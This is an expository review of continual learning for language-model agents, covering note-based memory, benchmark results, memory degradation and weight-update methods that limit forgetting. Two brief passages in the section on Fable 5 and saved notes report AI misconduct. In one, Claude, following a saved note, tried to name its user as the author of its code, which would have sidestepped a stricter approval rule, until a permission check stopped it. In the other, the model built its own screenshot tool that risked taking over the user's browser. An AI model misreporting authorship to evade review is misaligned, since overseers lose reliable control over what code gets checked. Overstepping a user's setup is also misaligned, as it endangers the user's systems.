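Tests of older models support Patel's point that results get worse as the context window fills. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Every model did worse with the longer text, by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. On *CorpusQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million.

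The best newer models lose much less accuracy. In the GraphWalks test, the model has to trace links through a large network of randomly named points in its context window. On the task of finding every point that links directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 99.96% at 256,000 tokens and 97.5% at a million, while GPT-5.5 fell from 90.1% to 58.5%. In a harder task, the model has to find all the points a certain number of links away, so each step depends on the one before. Mythos 5 fell from 91.1% to 79.4% on this task, and GPT-5.5 from 73.7% to 45.4%.

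Performance drops much more on long texts for some models than for others of about the same age, so a large drop can be avoided. That supports Amodei's view that better training can fix most of the problem. But GraphWalks tests only whether a model can find and combine exact facts. Byrnes doubts that a model can learn a new subject from a million tokens of textbooks, and a model could do well on GraphWalks without being able to do that.

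### Prosaic continual learning

A proposal called "prosaic continual learning" would use long context windows and good notes, and would require no theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window permanently, such as that a client prefers German. It also writes detailed documentation, which it stores on disk and looks up when needed.

The proposal includes a rough calculation of how long the space for notes would last. Suppose the model has a million-token window and reserves half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, it adds 10,000 tokens a day and fills the other 500,000 in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which inherits the notes, rewrites them more briefly, and perhaps has a longer window, so the process can continue.

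A thousand tokens per task is generous, because many notes could just give the location of the documentation. If the agent added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. But 50 days is shorter than the interval between models, which the researchers in Patel's September discussion put at about three months. For the space to last 90 days, the notes would have to average no more than about 555 tokens per task. Half a million tokens of notes would also take up 123 GB in the illustrative model above and, at Fable 5's price for reused text, add 50 cents to each call to the model.

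Writing good notes is hard. The model has to identify what it learned in the current session, since a fresh copy will already know the rest, and predict how that copy will interpret the note. The proposal is to teach this through reinforcement learning. One copy would do a task and write notes, and another would use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The score would depend on how well both copies did, with a penalty for long notes. Including unrelated tasks should teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. This training method is still a sketch and has not been tested experimentally.

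### The July 2026 study of a bank's agents

*Learning on the Job* measured what notes can do when the weights stay frozen. Its agents handled 97 customer-service tasks for a simulated bank, with GPT-5.2 playing the customers. The agents had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents. A task succeeded if the bank's database ended in the correct state, which a computer could check.

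Each agent went through all the tasks four times. One version could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between rounds. Another wrote notes after learning whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model and feedback | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
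| Mistral Large, told only whether it succeeded | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, also given corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

With corrections, Mistral Large succeeded 2.6 times as often as it did without memory, and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without memory never solved. Sonnet 5 started from a much higher level and still improved by a factor of 1.6. Agents with and without memory did about equally well in the first round. Sonnet 5 with corrections then rose from 26 successes to 48 in the fourth round, while the version without memory stayed flat.

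The notes also worked for a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Sonnet 5's notes, more often than with its own. Sonnet 5 reached 31.4% with notes from Mistral Large, the weaker model. A company could therefore keep what its agents have learned when it changes models, as the prosaic proposal requires.

The study is good evidence that notes help when the same situations recur. It doesn't show that they help with new kinds of task, because the agents attempted the same 97 tasks in every round, though the conversations varied. The feedback was also always correct, and The Memory Company ran each version only once. Some of the 22 newly solved tasks may have been solved by luck. The 84 tasks were those that the version without memory had failed four times, and it would probably have solved a few of them in a second run.

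Storing a correct note doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it and apply it properly. Mistral Large never solved 62 of those 84 tasks, even though it received the correct actions after each failure. When it solved a task with corrections, it solved the same task again in the next round only 65% of the time.

### What Anthropic measured for Claude Fable 5

When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that letting the model save notes in files improved its play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times as often. Anthropic didn't publish the scores, so the improvement could be small or large. The system card has no separate test of memory files among its capability evaluations. According to Snorkel AI, Anthropic also used a public benchmark, Continual Learning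 Bench, to show that Fable 5 outperformed systems built on its Opus and Sonnet models.

Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that stronger models write better notes. In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Anthropic's Lance Martin (2026) compares models that played Pokémon with access to a folder for notes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote narrow tactical notes and made little progress, while a later model wrote more strategic ones and got much further. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough* summarises a similar comparison by Martin on database questions. Sonnet 4.6 mostly saved failures and guesses about what had gone wrong. Opus 4.7 marked its uncertain guesses but typically checked only about 17% of them. Fable 5 checked up to 73% and turned the results into reusable rules.

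Even Fable 5's underlying model sometimes failed to use what it had saved. Anthropic reviewed 886 cases of its staff using a nearly final version day to day. One recurring problem, labelled "Correction fails", was that the model repeated an error even though the correction was in its notes or the user had already given it. In one session, the model built its own screenshot tool, which risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. Its memory already recorded the user's preference for a different tool, which worked on the first try.

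### Wrong lessons and lost details

A mistake in a note can do more harm than a mistake in a single session, because the agent will repeat it in later sessions. In one of Martin's Pokémon experiments, the agent saved a wrong note about its location and then fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs. Anthropic's remedy, which it calls "dreaming", corrects the notes by comparing them with records of past sessions while the agent isn't working. With the corrected notes, the agent avoided the trapdoor. Martin calls this an anecdote and had to play many games to find it, though he says dreaming also helped in other tests.

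Notes can preserve bad conduct as well as false beliefs. Anthropic requires two approvals for code written by an agent and one for code written by a person. In one session Anthropic reviewed, Claude had saved an instruction to name its user as the author of its code, and it tried to follow that instruction until a permission check stopped it. This matters for Amodei's hope that fixed weights make agents easier to trust, because the saved instruction affected Claude's behavior without any change to its weights.

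A correct lesson can do harm if an agent applies it to the wrong task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, had an agent repair several kinds of faulty program and save short written rules. An agent that never updated its rule averaged 0.775 on their scale. Applying a rule learned on one kind of fault to all the others lowered the average to 0.713, while using it only on the original kind raised the average to 0.816. However, most real work lacks the labels that identified each kind of task in this benchmark.

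Repeatedly rewriting notes can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without notes. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

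Zhang's web summary, *Useful memories become faulty*, shows how this happens. In one puzzle, the model had to recolour the largest object, and its first note mentioned size. After 50 rewrites, the note referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader couldn't tell what to measure. Each version sounded plausible, but the model was summarising its own summary and couldn't recover what it had dropped.

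More capable models had the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues also let agents inspect, revise and delete their notes freely over 400 steps.

| Model | No memory | Best score with notes | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first and then declined, and only Sonnet 5 ended above where it had started. The banking study had no such decline, perhaps because its system saved a separate rule for each episode, protected verified rules from changes and ran for only four rounds.

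Zhang and colleagues found that keeping raw records of past attempts worked about as well as the lesson-writing systems they tested, and often better. Martin similarly recommends keeping a permanent log of long sessions that the agent can search when a summary has left something out. That could help with Patel's complaint that Claude Code undid improvements after forgetting the reason for them. But raw records keep growing, so the agent eventually has to search or compress them. The prosaic proposal relies on each new model to shorten the notes it inherits, the kind of step that went wrong in these experiments. Its detailed documentation would provide some protection if the new model consulted it as well as the old notes.

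### Skills that are hard to write down

The banking study tested knowledge that suits written notes, since a bank's policy is already a set of rules. For a skill like video editing, an agent could store examples instead, such as the cuts Patel rejected next to the ones he approved. The puzzle experiments give this approach some support. Agents that read only their written lessons did no better than agents without memory, while agents that read the original solutions did much better.

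But examples don't always convey the skill, as Fable 5.1's crowded chart for Epoch AI showed. They also take up far more space than rules, especially for video work.

Under the prosaic proposal, notes mainly supply information, and gains in general ability come from the next model. That works for skills that the developer's ordinary training will improve anyway. But that training is unlikely to teach the model one client's taste in editing, unless someone trains it on the client's own work.

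## What tests of learning from experience have found

Most tests of AI can't measure learning from experience because the agent starts every task from the same state. The banking study ran the same 97 tasks four times, which shows whether notes help an agent with situations it has met before. In 2026, several groups built tests of whether experience also helps with new tasks.

### What a test needs

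Running an ordinary benchmark's tasks one after another isn't enough to test learning from experience. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (August 2026), Berkeley PhD student Parth Asawa gives the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Solving its first problem doesn't help anyone much with the second, so even a perfect learner would show little improvement.

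Asawa sets three conditions for a fair test. Experience must make possible improvements that a more capable model couldn't achieve without it. The tasks must share some structure that the agent isn't told about but can discover, such as a poker opponent's habits. The agent must also get feedback, such as an error message or the right answer.

Even with suitable tasks, a high score may only mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice. In one run it keeps whatever it has stored from earlier tasks, and in the other they reset it before every task. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the two scores:

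$$g_t = r_t^{\text{keep}} - r_t^{\text{reset}}.$$

To compare systems that start at different levels, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{keep}} - \bar{r}^{\text{reset}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{reset}}}.$$

Here are invented scores for two systems on four tasks, with a maximum of 100.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
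|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, keeps its experience | 80 | 76 | 86 | 66 | 77 |
| A, reset each time | 80 | 75 | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| B, keeps its experience | 40 | 45 | 65 | 50 | 50 |
| B, reset each time | 40 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 35 |

System A scores higher throughout, but it gained only 2 of a possible 25 points, or 8%. System B gained 15 of a possible 65, or 23%. B's score drops on the fourth task because that task was harder, as the reset run shows, and not because B forgot what it had learned. Experience raised B's score more on that task than on any other.

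Asawa concedes that a system can look good on this measure by starting badly. The benchmark therefore also reports the cost of a run and the score itself, compared with that of GPT-5.4 without memory.

### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has 301 tasks in six domains. Two or three outside experts checked whether each domain was realistic and whether a person would improve at it with practice.

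| Domain | Tasks | What the agent does | What experience can teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 | Fixes issues in one codebase | How the code is organised |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Maps the channels in use from a series of scans | Which transmitters exist, even when silent |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimates patient survival across clinical studies | How the studies' definitions relate |
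| Databases | 40 | Answers questions about an unfamiliar database | What its obscure names and formats mean |
| Poker | 120 | Plays hands against an opponent with fixed habits | How to exploit those habits |
| Sales | 12 | Forecasts furniture sales | How each store's sales grow |

In the database domain, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and change formats. They tell the agent about the change, but it has to work out which parts of its knowledge still hold.

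The simplest system keeps the whole history in the context window, which is plain in-context learning. Others write notes. In a notepad system, the model updates its own notes at each step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it revises after each task. Asawa and colleagues also tested the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long histories. The June paper and the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, as of 25 November 2026, give slightly different results for the same 12 systems.

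| System | Model | Gain, June 2026 | Gain, 25 November 2026 | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
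| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 15.5% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 8.1% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, which cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history in context with the same model and gained less than half as much. But it is doubtful for Mem0, which did as well as the full history in June and better in November. The margins of error for the top five systems in June were about 4 to 9 points, so their order means little. The best of them captured only a quarter of the available improvement.

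The averages also combine very different results across domains. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales and 44% in databases, while no system learned much from the clinical studies. The top system barely improved at poker or in the codebase.

Some of the failures look odd to a person. In the sales domain, an agent made a forecast that was too high, overcorrected to one that was too low, then returned to the first instead of trying something in between. Around the fifteenth clinical study, another agent dismissed useful definitions as belonging to "a different study schema" that did not exist. Agents also held on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them. Asawa suspects that written notes make this worse, because a model relies on what it has already written and is slow to revise it.

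### Newer models and better memory

On 25 November, the leaderboard had no model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, so it didn't include Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI provides a little independent evidence from a test in which agents play the opening of a game ten times. When the software compresses the history, the agents can keep specific information only through their notes. Only the Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more history before each compression.

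*Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives scores from October for other recent models. The researchers mixed the benchmark's 301 tasks with 97 banking tasks, so that a poker hand might follow a database question, and compared ways of keeping the history. In the simplest, every task added to one shared history. In another, a language model sorted the tasks into groups by reading their instructions, and each group had its own history. The last version could also choose a different kind of memory for each group. The highest possible score is 1.

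| Model | No memory | One shared history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

A single history was almost useless when it mixed different tasks, as most jobs do. Sorting the history by task recovered a good deal of the learning, and this took only a prompt, with no new training. That favours the view that continual learning is a near-term engineering problem, at least for tasks as easy to tell apart as poker and databases.

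Better filtering of notes also helps. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, removed stored notes one at a time and checked whether the agent did better without them. Across four existing memory systems and three of the benchmark's domains, between 12% and 33% of the notes made the agent perform worse. Their own system accepts a note at once if the environment has directly confirmed it, but holds back general rules until later tasks support them. It scored higher overall than the full history with each of the four models they tried. This result overturned the June finding, then about four months old, that plain history wins.

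### Changing from one kind of task to another

How far gains carry over depends on how much the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, online research and language reasoning. One kind was designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions or evidence, while the other didn't guarantee this. On the first kind, some memory designs helped clearly more than others. On the second, and on separate tasks held back for testing, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agents worse.

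Chen, Huang and colleagues measured the damage in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (October 2026). Their agent, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, did 50 tasks of one kind and then 50 of another, without being told about the switch. After each block, they tested it on fresh tasks of every kind in the sequence. They tried three ways of learning without changing the weights. GEPA rewrites the agent's standing instructions, ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each task and retrieves the most similar one, and Meta-Harness can edit the agent's instructions, files and code.

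| Method | Gain on the kind just practised | Loss on other kinds | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

*Percentage points, averaged over four sequences. The losses include temporary ones, so the rows don't add up.*

The worst forgetting came from two kinds of task that looked alike. In the first, users left out information and the agent had to ask for it. GEPA raised accuracy on these tasks by 15.5 points. In the second, users supplied everything and the agent lost marks for unnecessary questions. After a block of the second kind, GEPA had rewritten the agent's instructions to act without asking, and only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

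ReasoningBank lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained, even though it deleted nothing. The two kinds of request were worded so similarly that it retrieved a lesson from the later kind for 52% of the earlier requests. It forgot nothing when the sequence moved between science experiments, software tools and databases. Office workers often face the harder case, for example when two clients send similar requests but want them handled in opposite ways. Sorting tasks by their instructions, as Philip and colleagues did, might fail there for the same reason.

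Learning from experience can also lower an agent's accuracy on tasks it has not yet seen. After two blocks of database work, GEPA's instructions to the agent included exploring before answering. This lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points on a set of tasks it had not yet seen, where it should have asked the user.

A simple way to prevent regressions is to test each change on earlier tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang found that successive improvements to an agent added up only when the process included a guard against regressions. That guard requires extra runs, and a real workplace can't always repeat last month's tasks.

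Ordinary benchmarks can measure the harm from accumulated history, though they can't measure the benefit well. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on up to 40 software fixes, or up to 20 personal-assistant tasks, in a single session. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average score as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower. The agents saved effort by reusing earlier work, but they also reused its mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after 130 contacts and kept using it in later tasks.

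Reliability fell even where the average barely changed. GPT-5.4's average on the software fixes fell by 0.2 points, but the share it got right in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. Results were worse with a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000. With the larger window, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-session level on the software fixes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points below its own.

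Training helped much more. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model on sequences of assistant tasks, rewarding it for results on later tasks as well as the current one. On software fixes, which it had never trained on, the model lost 6.0 points in a long session, compared with 21.9 for the same model trained on single tasks. Amodei expects training on long contexts to solve problems with long contexts. This result is the most direct evidence for that so far, though it shows that earlier tasks did less harm, not that the model learned more from them.

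### A harder exam with an ambiguous score

The *Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments, covering 89 occupations from finance to healthcare. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments build on earlier files, preferences and methods. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best of the 17 combinations of agent software and model, passing 47.7% of the assignments and completing 23.3% of the series. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

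These scores are low, but they don't show how much the agents learned. The exam mainly compares agents that get one attempt at each assignment with agents that get feedback and a second attempt after failing. The second attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That gain measures how well an agent corrects its work on an assignment, which is easier than doing better on the next one.

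A short calculation shows the difficulty. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment, and no ability to learn, would pass

$$\frac{0.75 + 0.75^2 + 0.75^3 + 0.75^4 + 0.75^5}{5} \approx 46\%$$

of the assignments and complete $0.75^5 \approx 24\%$ of the series. Opus 5's results are almost the same. It may have learned while the assignments got harder, or it may not have learned at all. A run with its memory wiped before each assignment would help to separate the two.

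### Whether stronger models learn more

The June results showed no sign that larger models gain more from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the larger Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Later results are more favourable to the stronger models. In the banking study from *Learning on the Job*, Claude Sonnet 5 used corrections to achieve about 20% of its remaining room for improvement, compared with 11% for Mistral Large. Mistral Large improved by a larger factor only because it started so low.

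The scores from Philip and colleagues roughly separate what a model learned from how well it performed without memory. With the best memory arrangement, Opus 5 scored 0.16 higher than Opus 4.7, but it already led by 0.12 without any memory, so about three-quarters of its lead did not come from experience. GPT-5.6 Sol learned the most of the four models, although it started below Opus 5.

Stronger models might learn more partly because they need less explanation. *AhaBench* (September 2026) tested models on problems before and after showing them a related example. When the example gave only the answer, GPT-5.4 rose from 56.5% to 73.9% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, a weaker model, from 15% to 25%. GPT-5.4 closed 40% of its gap to a perfect score, and Doubao 12%. With a worked procedure, Doubao reached 85% and GPT-5.4 95.7%. Each model's scores count only the problems it answered in all three conditions,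 so the two may have been scored on different problems. If the pattern holds, stronger models have an advantage at work, where a manager is more likely to say that something is wrong than to write out how to do it.

### What the tests leave out

None of these scores has a human score to compare it with. Snorkel AI says it is working on human baselines for some Continual Learning Bench tasks. Until it has them, nobody can say whether capturing 25% of the available gain is far below what a new employee would manage.

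Most of the sequences are also short. Those in Continual Learning Bench run from 12 sales forecasts to 120 poker hands, while Asawa points out that people work through hundreds or thousands of tasks. The mixed sequence from Philip and colleagues had 398 tasks, but no more than 120 of any one kind. An agent that improves over 40 tasks might level off by the 100th, or its notes might get worse, as they did in the puzzle experiments.

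The tests leave out tacit skills because a computer has to score the work or an AI has to check it against a written list, and neither method works well for judging a client's taste. Asawa says learning one person's preferences is very hard to test because simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones. The case of Patel's video editor therefore remains untested.

Nearly all the systems kept their weights frozen as well. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates the weights, partly because they lacked computing power. Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from better memory, but thinks that changing the weights will matter more in the long run. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) offers an early hint that updating the weights can help. On one adversarial task, doing so carried over better to later situations than in-context learning did, and caused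 less forgetting. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark meant to cover both approaches. But outside researchers can't freely retrain models such as Claude Opus 5, so public tests can't yet show how much the strongest models would learn if their weights could change.

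## Updating a model's weights without losing old skills

Training a model on one client's work might teach it things that are hard to capture in notes, such as when to cut a video. But training that adds a new skill often damages old ones, and after enough training a network can become worse at learning anything new.

### How new training damages old skills

A neural network's skills share weights. Many of the weights that help a model write French also help it fix code. At each training step, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how the error on the current examples would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. If every example comes from the new task, the gradient doesn't include error on the old task, so the model can get worse at it.

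Let $\nabla L_{\text{old}}$ and $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients for the two tasks, and $\eta$ the size of the step. One step of training on the new task changes the error on the old task by about

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

When the gradients for the old and new skills mostly agree, their dot product is positive and learning the new skill also improves the old one. When they conflict, the old skill gets worse, and when they are at right angles, it hardly changes.

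A network can forget an old skill even when it has room for both the old and the new one. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The new task is to output 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only $w_1$ affects that output, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The network now outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone doesn't change $w_2$.

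In language models, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the weights that give each token its score as the possible next word. Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the others, so a token that never appears in the new data gets pushed down every time. These downward pushes are tiny, but Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales them into full-sized steps. A one-line change to Adam removed part of the forgetting, between 39% and 68%, in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. The fix applies when the new data leave out much of the vocabulary.

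Loss of plasticity is the reverse problem, in which earlier training makes later learning harder. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) turned two standard image collections into long sequences of tasks. Networks of many designs gradually lost the ability to learn the next task. One possible cause is that some units stop responding to any input. These units receive no gradient, so further training can't revive them.

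### Older remedies

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between the tasks would lead to the solution of 3 and −1. The hippocampus may do something similar by replaying stored events to the slower-learning neocortex. But the store of old examples keeps growing, and someone who adapts another company's model usually can't get the original training data.

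Another remedy protects the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was to the old task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, both weights were equally important. The penalty would hold $w_2$ at 1 and leave $w_1$ somewhere between 1 and 3, which solves neither task. Protecting each weight separately can therefore miss a solution that requires several weights to change together.

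To counter loss of plasticity, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least-used units after each example. The network therefore always has some fresh units, and in their tests it seemed able to keep learning indefinitely. Rich Sutton, one of the inventors, told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. But the experiments showed only that networks could keep learning new image tasks, which a network can do while forgetting the old ones.

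### Lampinen's case that scale has changed the problem

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Developers already train language models in several stages, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Lampinen points out that this wouldn't work if each stage destroyed what the model had learned in the one before.

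He credits size and pretraining. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are closer to right angles, so an update for one task does less harm to the others. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. By his account, several studies found that the damage is greatest near the output, while earlier layers keep much of the old knowledge, so retraining the output layers can restore the old skills fairly easily. *A Deafening Silence* found the damage in a similar place, but editing the affected weights after training recovered less than 5% of the loss.

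The evidence on how model size affects forgetting is mixed. Fallah and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues as showing that larger language models forget more. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 study of forgetting, cites work by Luo and colleagues for the opposite conclusion. Staged training is also easier than learning on the job, because a developer can choose the order of the material, mix in old data, and repeat a stage that goes wrong, while an agent at work has to learn from whatever comes up.

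Lampinen thinks the real shortfall is in cumulative learning, where each skill makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on very many tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience should allow. Preventing forgetting would not fix this, since a model could keep every old skill and still learn the next one slowly.

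Lampinen thinks developers might only need to combine existing methods, by having a model write notes, retrieve them and later train on them. Or they might have to remove the boundary between learning in the context window and learning in the weights, which isn't as sharp in brains. The first approach would be mostly engineering and the second would be research, and he doesn't claim to know which will be needed.

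### Training on the model's own answers

The choice of training method affects how much a model forgets. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Both could bring the model to the same level on the new task, but its scores on unrelated tests fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed with reinforcement learning. A robot model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found it across tasks and models.

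The explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more common, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Someone else's answers can pull the model much further away. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the distance on questions from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

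where $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi$ is the same for the trained model. The distance is zero if training changed nothing. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

They then gave the image network supervised examples chosen to keep this distance as small as possible, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from staying close to the original model, which other methods can also do. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives one reason why even correct examples do harm. In a simple mathematical model, the learner also picks up the style of the examples, which can shift its judgement on tasks it had already mastered.

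Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, which everyday work rarely supplies. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for scores by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student is given only a question and writes an answer. The teacher is also given an expert's answer to that question. It calculates probabilities for each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if certain text were in its context window when it isn't.

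A model with 7 billion parameters learned three skills in a row this way and kept all of them. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. The researchers also trained the model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. It then answered 89% of questions completely correctly without the articles in its context window, close to the 91% it scored when given the right article. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 80%.

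Self-distillation took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and the model still lost a little of its earlier ability. The method also depends on how well the model learns from its context. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. If that trend continues, better models will make the method better without any new idea, which would favour the view that this is an engineering problem. But the trend is based on only three model sizes and one set of science questions.

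Other researchers have found more forgetting. In July, before O'Neill's September warning about repeated small updates for a single company, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) reported a test of this kind in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it about the first nineteen, and some questions required the model to use a fact, not just repeat it.

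| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the version |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

Training on the student's own answers helped, as Shenfeld and colleagues would expect, but supervised training on varied examples helped more. This may be partly because the model was small, and self-distillation works poorly in small models. A new employee hears more than twenty facts in a morning, but after twenty facts even the best method had lost more than half of the answers.

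Retention depended almost entirely on how the model learned the later facts. After ten of them, it answered 44% to 48% of the questions about an earlier fact if the later ones came as varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the boost in likelihood that training had given it. This fits Lampinen's view that much forgotten knowledge survives inside the network, but that knowledge is little help if the model can't use it.

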